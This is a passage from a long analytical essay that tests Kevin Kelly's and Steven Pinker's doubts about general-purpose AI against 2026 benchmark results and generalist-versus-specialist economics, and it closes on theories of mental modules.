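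What people count as AGI also changes over time. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about semantics. They answer that what a field calls its main goal affects what its researchers build, and that believing humans are general encourages researchers merely to imitate people. They may be right, which would be a reason to aim for something other than a copy of human abilities, but it wouldn't show that a broadly capable system is impossible. LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about something no definition can settle. LeCun expects that language models will not lead to the kind of intelligence he wants, while Hassabis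 counts foundation models among the systems that are general in his sense.

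## How broad and how uneven are today's language models?

The best language models of late 2026 do so many kinds of work that Kelly's forecast has failed, at least by the AI Act's definition of "general-purpose". No theorem rules out a broadly competent system, so the forecast depended on what engineers would manage to build. But the same models are unreliable at some jobs that look much easier than the ones they do well. Kelly and Pinker would expect this unevenness, which supports a different claim from Kelly's forecast.

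### What Pinker thought AI could do

In his chapter for *Possible Minds*, Pinker wrote that AI was nowhere near general intelligence, "if that concept is even coherent". He thought it succeeded only on problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, an enormous set of training examples, and an immediate, precise measure of success. The environment also had to stay the same, and the problem could not require "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". He called each system "an idiot savant" that had a brittle grasp of its own problem and could rarely handle a different one.

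This was a fair description of the best-known AI of the 2010s. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else.

In the June 2022 exchange that Aaronson hosted, Pinker called GPT-3 "unquestionably awesome" at continuing a text and admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do had been wrong. But he argued that the main purpose of human language is to express and perceive intentions, which GPT-3 was not designed to do. He thought this explained why nobody was using it "to answer their email or write an article or legal brief", except as a demonstration. He also doubted that bigger versions would stop making silly mistakes, because they would still lack a model of the world.

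OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and the remark about email was soon out of date. In *Slop Style*, a post from November 2026, Kelly complains of the opposite problem, listing emails, homework, journal articles and résumés among the AI products that people see every day. Lawyers use the models too, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

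Pinker's list of conditions is a better test than his remark about email because researchers can remove the conditions one at a time and see whether the models still succeed.

### Abstract reasoning in physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the condition about reasoning. They asked specialists for unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics, with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess, and collected 50 on subjects from airflow over a plate to black holes. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one in a day or less without AI, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. They tested five AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them write and run programs and search the web. Each agent tried each problem once, without hints and usually with a limit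 of eight hours.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.33. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models with freely downloadable weights solved 27 and 21. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

One problem asked for the Page time of a certain kind of black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out. To solve it, an agent had to find a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, rework the equations for four, and write a program that could solve them without failing where they are ill-behaved. One of the earlier paper's authors took about a day to do this. Astra and Opus adapted the equations correctly. Gemini and one of the downloadable models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged,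 an example of the brittleness Pinker described.

This is hard to call anything other than stepwise, abstract reasoning. But Pinker's other conditions still applied. Every problem had one checkable answer, and the physics literature is a large training set. Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems even without web access, which Chandra and colleagues take as evidence that the models have memorised much of that literature. The problems also extended known techniques to new cases and needed no new theories. Because Astra was tested on only 50 problems, once each, its underlying success rate could be as low as about 89%.

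Chandra and colleagues add that physicists have to choose interesting problems, and to find an easier but still worthwhile one when the first proves too hard. In their experience, agents do both poorly, although they say they cannot quantify this.

### Work without a fixed answer

Persuasion meets fewer of Pinker's conditions, because there is no correct output and the other person can reply in ways nobody planned. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AIs were commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade people by giving them information. A control group chatted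 with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

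In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of their £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9,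 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations disappeared within about five months.

A general-purpose system only has to be competent, and models that tie with some of the best debaters in the world are more than competent. These results don't show, however, that the models understand people better than canvassers do.

Medical diagnosis has a right answer, but to reach it a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a simulation of this process that Microsoft published in Science in October. Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, gives more details. Microsoft's MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors who each propose diagnoses, then choose tests, argue and check the result. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the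 New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians got 22% right unaided and 36% with textbooks and the internet. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians in the comparison were generalists, and Park relays TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. The study also couldn't show whether patients would do better, because it included no real patients. It is weaker evidence of general-purpose AI because Microsoft built the panel specifically for diagnosis, but the models inside such a panel need not be medical ones. Ticong (2025) reports in *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* that tests of an earlier version used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, whose chatbots also write emails and code.

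No single model took all these tests, so a strict defender of Kelly could say that the physics, persuasion and diagnosis results show three capable systems and no general one. But Chandra and colleagues also used Astra, Opus and Gemini to help write their evaluation code, analyse the results and prepare the manuscript. One model helped with research calculations, programming and scientific writing for the same paper, and these are ordinarily considered distinct tasks.

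### Problems that nobody set them up to solve

Pinker's phrase "idiot savant" was mainly about transfer, the ability to move from familiar problems to new ones. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game but the leading language models scored below 1%, a result that fitted Pinker's description well.

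It fitted for about eight months, until GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model in the physics study, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models in November. ARC Prize reported these figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The 30-point gap raises the question of whether the setup counts as part of the system. A setup determines what a model sees and what it can do between moves, so a better one can reveal an ability the model already had, but it can also perform part of the task itself. The adapted score is more useful for judging whether an AI can play new games, since people can use the model with that setup, but the standard score is fairer for comparing models with each other or with people.

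Neither score proves that the model can handle anything unfamiliar. Developers had eight months to study what the test demands and could have trained their models on similar games. But the result shows that the failure in March did not reflect a permanent limit of language models.

### Where the same systems fail

Language models also fail at some ordinary tasks. Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of October's answers were wrong or out of date. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got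 similar results on the website.

A person who can do physics research can normally also look up the date of an election. Finding the date may be harder for a language model in one respect, because election rules vary by place and change over time, and old answers remain in the training data. This helps explain the model's failure, but it is still failing at a task that a local election office does routinely.

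Computer scientists call this pattern "jagged intelligence". Melanie Mitchell, who studies how people and machines form concepts, argues in The Yale Review that people who have one skill often have similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for AI. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, yet models did much worse on problems like this than on the originals. Mitchell also describes chatbots that summarise real books accurately and then summarise nonexistent ones just as confidently.

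The Apple study used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well correctly ignore the small kiwis. Mitchell argues more broadly that the failures "have not gone away" as models improve, and the errors about voting suggest this was still true in late 2026.

Mitchell's point is compatible with the strong correlations between models' test scores. A model that outscores others on one test tends to outscore them on other tests too, but it can still perform unevenly across tasks.

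*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives the best-known profile of one model's strengths and weaknesses. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth up to 10 points. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57 and the older GPT-4 scored 27. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 4 for vision and 0 for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 is now an old model, so its individual scores are a poor guide to Astra, but they show that the same total can describe very different abilities. A new employee who scored 57 by being mediocre at everything could slowly learn the job, while one with GPT-5's profile might do excellent work on the first day but would remember nothing from it the next morning.

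Averages can also hide unevenness within a single job. If a model does nine steps of a ten-step job almost perfectly and can't do the tenth, its average is close to 90% but it never finishes the job. A manager can give the tenth step to a person, but only if the manager knows which step it is. Jaggedness makes that step hard to identify, because it may look no harder than the rest.

### Has AGI arrived?

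Some people conclude from this record that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes the novelist Robin Sloan as saying that "generality has been achieved". Sloan argues that the key word in AGI is "general". Earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold were each trained for a particular purpose. Language models were too, but their training turned out to make them useful for a vast range of other purposes.

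In a 2026 Nature article, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued that AI has reached human-level intelligence. They think critics who demand perfection or mastery of every subject ask for too much, since no person has either.

Mitchell's objections apply to much of the evidence for this view. People who design tests for humans assume that the test-taker hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. Some models were also trained on the test questions themselves. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones. Chandra and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using unpublished questions, though some of the experts had used AI while solving them, so a few answers could have leaked. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the models "generalize dramatically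 worse than people".

*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so a machine that beats individuals on tests has not surpassed it. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks AI is about to outdo humanity as a whole, but a weaker one to Sloan, who argued about the range of things that one system can do.

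The two sides agree about most of the facts. Sloan would not be surprised if a chatbot got a polling date wrong, and Mitchell accepts that the models can greatly assist or even replace people in some fields. They disagree about how much reliability, and what kinds of learning, "general" requires. Today's models meet the AI Act's standard for a general-purpose system, but it is still open whether they meet Hassabis's standard for AGI, which is the ability to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can. The main doubt is whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a person does, and none of the tests above lasted long enough to show this.

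### What Pinker has said since ChatGPT

Pinker has changed his mind about what language models can do, but not about AGI. In Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, a late 2023 interview, he said the models had learned to use language competently, including subtle points of grammar, from examples alone and without built-in constraints on the form of the rules. He said the linguist Noam Chomsky considered this impossible, and that it was something he himself "would have guessed is unlikely". For instance, ChatGPT could distinguish the structures of "Tex is eager to please" and "Tex is easy to please". Pinker thought it was "a stretch" to deny that such models are intelligent in some way.

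He still thought language models were poor models of a child's mind. By his estimate, a child would have to listen to sentences for about 30,000 years to receive as much data as they do. He also pointed out that they make things up. When he asked ChatGPT for his own biography, about a quarter of the statements were wrong, including one that named the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, an intellectual adversary, as his doctoral supervisor. He blamed these errors on the models' design, which he said gives them statistics about words but no representation of facts. In Air Mail's *Last Enlightenment Man*, he again said that the tendency to make things up is "built into the architecture", and gave this as his reason for using AI little.

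The physics results make that diagnosis look too simple. A system that only had statistics about which words go together should not be able to correct experts' unpublished calculations, although Astra's ability to run programs and check its own work must have helped. The errors about voting show that false statements remain a problem, whatever causes them.

Pinker's doubts about generality have become more practical. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded after ChatGPT's release, he granted that some program for a universal computer could converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. This is close to saying that a very general machine is a coherent idea. But he didn't expect companies to build one and saw no reason to want one. He thought that hoping ChatGPT would eventually drive was "just the wrong approach."

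Driving is a sensible example, since it needs fast reactions and other kinds of knowledge. Yet ChatGPT's successors have become general-purpose without it.

### What Kelly has said since ChatGPT

Kelly has written about language models with more enthusiasm than Pinker has, and his descriptions of them fit his 2017 forecast less and less well. He wrote the memo *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025) in late 2024 and reposted it because he thought it still held up. In it, he insisted on talking about "AIs, plural". He expected the main commercial products to combine dozens of types of intelligence, and hundreds of other species of AI to do specialised work such as driving or diagnosing illness.

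A product that combines dozens of types of intelligence could easily be general-purpose, whatever its maker calls the parts. Kelly's example of diagnosis has not worked out quite as he expected, since Microsoft's specialised panel could use general models.

In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, Kelly suggested that the models' range comes from the reasoning contained in the structure of essays and scientific papers, some of which a program picks up as it learns to continue such texts. He found it surprising that extending the patterns of language could produce "some level of intelligence that is useful beyond language". He thought the models still lacked intuition, continuous learning and disruptive insight, and suspected that making them bigger would bring diminishing returns.

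By November 2026 Kelly was calling AI a "magic genie". *New Units of Knowledge*, a companion to the post about slop, discusses what happens to the economy if AI becomes "a general partner, for any chore we choose". The post about slop describes agents that turn technical papers into music videos. Kelly says this takes at least five kinds of expertise, from understanding the science to writing songs and choreography. He calls it "a job for a superhuman" because very few people could even attempt it.

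The man who predicted that no AI would be general-purpose now writes about a general partner for any chore. He doesn't mention the earlier prediction in either post, and he still holds much of his earlier view. He writes that some chores will be easy for one genie and nearly impossible for another, so people will go to different genies for different jobs. He adds that no single AI will ever be as smart as all of them together.

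### How one system can be both broad and uneven

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do competently, and unevenness is how much its performance varies across tasks. A system can be both broad and uneven. A model that can do research physics, write software and compete with champion debaters has enough range to be general-purpose, even if its answers about polling places are unreliable.

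Kelly could save his forecast by adopting the stronger of its two readings, that no AI will excel at every mode of thinking. No current model does, and GPT-5's score of zero for forming new memories is only part of the evidence. But hardly anyone in the debate expected an AI to excel at everything. The forecast was interesting in 2017 because people took it to mean that AI would remain a collection of specialised tools.

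The unevenness is better evidence for his claim that there is no single scale. Astra can do calculations in more areas of physics than any one physicist, but an election clerk may be more reliable about the local voting rules, so neither Astra nor the clerk is better at everything.

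## Must a general-purpose system lose to specialised ones?

A general-purpose system does not have to lose to specialised ones. General language models have beaten purpose-built systems in programming, finance and medicine, and have caught up with them in olympiad mathematics, although none plays chess as well as a chess engine. A specialist would probably do at least as well as a generalist if it had the same budget, but it seldom does.

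Kelly's remark about the Swiss-army mind rests on what he called, on The Technium, an engineering maxim for everything "made or born": "You can only have tradeoffs." His few sentences on the subject contain three claims of different strength:

- **Equal budgets:** if two teams have the same data, computing power and skill, the team that builds for one task will do that task better.
- **Every task:** whatever the budgets, some specialised system beats the generalist at each thing it does.
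- **Mediocrity:** the generalist is not very good at anything.

A general-purpose system that beat the best existing specialist at even one task would refute the claim that specialists win at every task, and one that excelled in a few fields would refute the claim that generalists must be mediocre at everything. Neither result would affect the claim that no generalist can beat the best program built for a task on the same budget, which is close to true by definition. Suppose we could compare every program that a team could build for $10 million and choose the best at translating Turkish contracts. No generalist in that set could beat it, because it was chosen as the best. But the chosen program may itself be a generalist, since translating contracts well requires understanding them. That depends on whether learning other things helps with the task or gets in the way.

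### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder and colleagues, is the fullest recent defence of Kelly's view. It starts from ecology. An organism that can live in many environments has traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one, so natural selection tends to favour organisms adapted to the place they live in. Markets put similar pressure on firms, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect customers to abandon AI models that are too costly or inaccurate for a job and switch to models that suit it better.

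The argument about finite resources also applies when the number of tasks is small. Learning two tasks together can help if they have something in common, but if they require conflicting changes to the model's parameters, learning each can worsen performance on the other. Researchers call this negative transfer. Specialisation can also help with planning. In the worst case, finding a good plan takes an impractical amount of computation, but an agent that handles only a restricted set of situations can avoid those cases. Goldfeder and colleagues think it highly unlikely that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will fold proteins as well as a specialist.

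Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a design that is already as good as possible, and nobody has shown that any AI system is near that point. Other designs can improve in many ways at once. A mutation that repairs a broken gene can help an animal almost anywhere. A new car is faster, safer and more economical than one from 1950, although its designers still had to trade speed against fuel economy. Some critics therefore go too far when they claim that whatever adapts an animal or a program to one environment must handicap it in another.

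Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a generalist might match the protein specialist if it developed specialised parts of its own, and they note that some large models already send each query to a selected group of parameters. One system could then predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as any specialist, using different parts for each task. The need for specialisation would then affect how a general-purpose system should be built, but it would no longer be a reason to expect that system to lose.

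They also accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They think engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

### Programming contests

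In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its own models. The first, o1, was a general model that reasons in writing before it answers. The second, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave it extra training on programming problems and a selection procedure that people had designed for the contest. The third, o3, was a later general model without that procedure.

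For o1-ioi, OpenAI split each problem into the subtasks for which the contest awards points. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, along with test inputs. Software then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on all of the tests, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtask. The contest allowed 50 submissions per problem. For o3, OpenAI generated about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

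| Model | Preparation for contests | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | IOI 2024 score, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | None beyond its general training | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | Extra training and a hand-designed procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | No hand-designed contest strategy | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360, so o3 passed it and o1-ioi fell far short. Specialising did help: it raised o1 from the 89th percentile of CodeForces competitors to the 98th. At the olympiad, the selection procedure added nearly 60 points compared with submitting 50 programs at random. But o3 reached the 99.8th percentile, and it had learned a similar trick in training without anyone designing it. When it couldn't easily check an answer, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the results.

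The specialist o1-ioi clearly lost to o3, but the two systems did not have equal resources. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version of o3 that took the olympiad problems had newer training data. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it. The result fits Goldfeder and colleagues' distinction quite well. Human knowledge of how to win contests became unnecessary with o3, but the gain from o1 to o1-ioi shows that specialising helped a model of a given strength.

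Engineers have continued to specialise models for the same contest. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, to gold level on the 2025 problems by generating, grouping and ranking programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a whole pipeline, from collecting problems to further training and repeated correction of the answers. Both start from a general language model, so the choice is often between a general model and the same model with extra preparation.

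### Mathematical olympiads

Specialised systems were ahead of general-purpose ones at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two of them. AlphaProof, which was trained on millions of problems, searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

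AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, which shows how well a narrow system can do. But people first had to translate all the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

A year later, general models did better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI's experimental model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools and within the students' time limits. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques and that the model was not specific to the olympiad. Google DeepMind's model, announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong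 and Lockhart, 2025), was less purely general, because the company had given it good solutions to other problems and some hints about the olympiad. Two months later, a version of the same Gemini model reached gold level at a university programming championship (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*), which AlphaGeometry 2 could not have entered.

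These models were not publicly available at the time. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new contests as soon as the problems are released, found that the best models it tried scored a little under 40% on the same olympiad. Aristotle, a system with components built for proving theorems, also reached gold level that year. So the best general and specialised systems were about equal, and ordinary general models were well behind both.

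By July 2026, the maths Olympiad was too easy to show whether general-purpose or specialised AI systems were better at mathematics. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a language model from the Chinese company RedNote, the lightest in a family of three, scored 42 out of 42. *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI and to a system from Axiom, a company that specialises in mathematics. All four got full marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants.

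Formal proof is a harder test for a generalist, because a single mistake in the Lean code invalidates the proof. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) started from the common assumption that general models are bad at formal proof, and confirmed it in one respect. General models that wrote each proof in one go solved under 10% of 60 olympiad-style problems, while specialised prover models solved 5% and Aristotle solved 48%.

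They then put a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inside a program called LEAP. The model first drafts an argument in ordinary language and translates it into Lean. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries to correct it, and if that fails, it breaks the problem into smaller statements and attempts those. The program keeps every statement the model proves so that later attempts can use it. The model also reviews its own plans and drops any that merely replace a problem with an equally hard one. With this help, it solved 70% of the problems.

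Kung and colleagues also used the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the median score was 2 out of 120. Gemini on its own solved none of them in 128 attempts at each, and Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised for Lean, also solved none. Aristotle solved nine. LEAP, a general coding agent and Axiom's specialised prover each solved all twelve. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its prover finished eight within the exam's time limit.

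Gemini had no special training as a prover, so its success is evidence against the idea that general models must be mediocre at exact work. But most of the improvement came from LEAP, which is a specialised program. Goedel-Prover-V2 is also fairly small, with 32 billion parameters. The comparison suggests that a strong general model combined with a specialised program can outperform a weaker model with specialised training.

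### Finance and medicine

In 2023, GPT-4, a general-purpose model, outscored specialised models on tests in finance and medicine. Bloomberg had trained its own language model, BloombergGPT, on text that was about half financial. GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, correctly answered about 76% of a standard set of multi-step questions about company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. Google adapted a general model to medicine, and the result, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without changing the model, by giving it similar questions with worked answers and combining several attempts.

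All of these models are now obsolete, and the comparisons were uneven because OpenAI had almost certainly spent far more on GPT-4 than Bloomberg had on its model. Still, the results show why a company might hesitate to build a specialist model from scratch. Bloomberg owned an archive of financial documents that hardly anyone could match, but for these questions it mattered less than a better general ability to read and calculate. An archive like that may be more useful if a general model can search it.

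### Chess and proteins

In chess, by contrast, specialised systems are better. The best engines are far stronger than any human and run on an ordinary phone. In August 2025, o3, the model that did so well in programming, won an exhibition tournament for language models. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating and is himself rated above 2800, estimated its rating at about 1200, the level of a casual player. Newer language models may play much better, but an engine examines millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a sentence about one.

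AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist. Its designers tailored its structure and training to that one problem, and it set a new standard of accuracy. A biologist who needs a protein's shape uses AlphaFold or a similar program, and would be unwise to rely on a chatbot's unaided guess.

Knowledge of other subjects helps much less in chess and protein folding than in finance and medicine. Almost nothing a system learns from law, history or cookery helps it choose a chess move, and a chess engine can generate as much practice material as it needs by playing against itself. Protein folding has a large public collection of measured structures, in a form quite unlike ordinary text. Answering a question about a company's accounts requires reading, arithmetic, some law and a general idea of how businesses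 work, and a system can learn most of that from other subjects. This difference explains the results better than Kelly's maxim, which implies that specialists should win in all four fields.

### Why a generalist can win, and what it costs

A generalist can also have a much larger budget than a specialist. Suppose each of a hundred industries would pay $1 million for an AI that does its work. A firm that serves one industry could spend $500,000 on skills that every industry needs, such as reading and reasoning, and $500,000 on that industry's own material. A firm that serves all hundred industries could spend the same $500,000 on each industry's material and still have $50 million for the shared skills, a hundred times as much as each specialist.

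A firm that spent $100 million on tax law alone would presumably build a system that beats the generalist at tax law. But in this example nobody would provide the money, because the tax work is worth only $1 million. So even if specialised systems win on equal budgets, we can infer little from that about which system will be better in practice.

Programming offers some evidence of how far skills are shared across tasks. Besides contest problems, OpenAI tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in existing software, and used no special strategy there. On that test, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. Contest problems and software repair are both programming, so this result doesn't show whether the same training makes a model better at diagnosis.

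Specialised systems keep an advantage in running costs. If a specialised program costs *F* to build and *s* per use, and a general model costs *g* per use, the specialised program becomes cheaper overall after *F*/(*g* − *s*) uses. If the program costs $50,000 to build and a hundredth of a cent per use, and the general model costs one cent per use, that is about five million uses. A bank that screens ten million payments a day would reach this point in half a day, while a museum that sorts 20,000 letters a year would need about 250 years. The museum would probably do better with the general model, even if the specialised program were slightly more accurate.

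Most kinds of work, like the museum's letters and unlike the bank's payments, don't come up often enough to justify a program of their own. This is a large part of the economic case for general-purpose systems. Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that markets favor systems that match their jobs, but a cheap system that people can use right away is a good match for many jobs.

A generalist can also use a specialist as a tool. A chatbot that can run programs can start a chess engine, give it the position and play the move it returns. The chatbot then plays as well as the engine, apart from any delay or mistake in passing the move along. Specialists would still be the best at chess, but a user could get their level of play without giving up the chatbot's breadth. The user gets this benefit whether or not the chatbot and the engine together count as one mind.

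### Driving and babysitting

Pinker asked about the driving program and the babysitter because he doubted that anyone would want a general system. In the debate that Aaronson hosted in June 2022, Pinker asked why engineers shouldn't build the best possible machine for each job, such as translating, emptying the dishwasher or predicting how proteins fold.

Pinker added an economic argument the following month. Driving has a simple goal and enormous rewards for success, yet many well-funded companies had been trying for years without managing to automate it, and what progress they had made came from engineering aimed specifically at driving. He asked what incentive there could be to multiply that effort by every task that humans do. He compared the idea with the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted in the 1960s, which are physically possible but would be very hard to make and of doubtful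 benefit.

Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks what benefit there could be in combining such different abilities, and points out how hard it would be to achieve even one of them. Aaronson thought this would have been sound practical advice to the first designers of computers, who had a century of work ahead of them, but no argument against the device that was eventually built.

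The analogy answers Pinker's doubts about demand well. Manufacturers could make one kind of processor by the million and leave the rest to software, which was cheaper than designing a new machine for every purpose. For most people, the phone has replaced the pocket calculator, the road atlas and the cheap camera, though professional photographers still carry a dedicated camera. The analogy is a weaker answer on difficulty, because people had to write a separate program for each thing a computer does. In 2022 it was fair to wonder who would do the equivalent work for a general AI, but training one model on a great deal of text turned out to do much of it.

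Breadth is also useful within a single job. An assistant that helps an importer may have to read a contract in Turkish, work out the interest on a late payment and write a polite letter about it. Three specialists could do this, but somebody would have to explain the dispute to each of them. Even driving and babysitting, which Pinker chose because they look unrelated, are combined when a parent drives children to school.

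He may still be right about the car. It has to react fast and run on a computer that fits under a seat, and its owner gains nothing from a system that can also handle contract law. A manufacturer could start from a general model, for what it has learned about roads and people, and keep only the parts that help with driving.

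## Is a language model one mechanism or many?

A carmaker could cut a general language model down to the parts that help with driving only if those parts can be separated from the rest. The separate-mechanisms claim implies that they should be separable, since it holds that intelligence is a collection of distinct mechanisms, each with knowledge of its own domain. Researchers have found some specialised parts inside language models, but also parts that the same model uses for very different subjects.

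### Where Pinker's gadgets come from

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the modern account of mental modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module handles one kind of input, works fast and automatically, and cannot use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because that knowledge doesn't reach the mechanism that estimates length. Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way but that reasoning could not, because anything a person knows may be relevant to it.

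The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of modules to reasoning. They relied partly on a puzzle in which people must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers but succeed when it is about who may drink beer, although the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people have a mechanism for catching cheats and no general one for logic, though other psychologists explain the result differently. They also argued that a learner without built-in knowledge couldn't get started, because success means something different in each domain, such as choosing food or choosing a mate. They compared the mind to a Swiss-army knife, as Kelly later did, but drew the opposite conclusion, that the knife is useful because each blade suits its job.

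Pinker popularized this view in *How the Mind Works* (1997), which describes the mind as a set of mental organs that natural selection shaped to solve problems our ancestors faced. His modules are looser than Fodor's. They may share information, and one module may be spread across the brain without a clear boundary. Pinker defines a module by the special job it does. This view is more plausible than one in which modules are isolated from each other, but it is also harder to refute by examining a system's internal structure.

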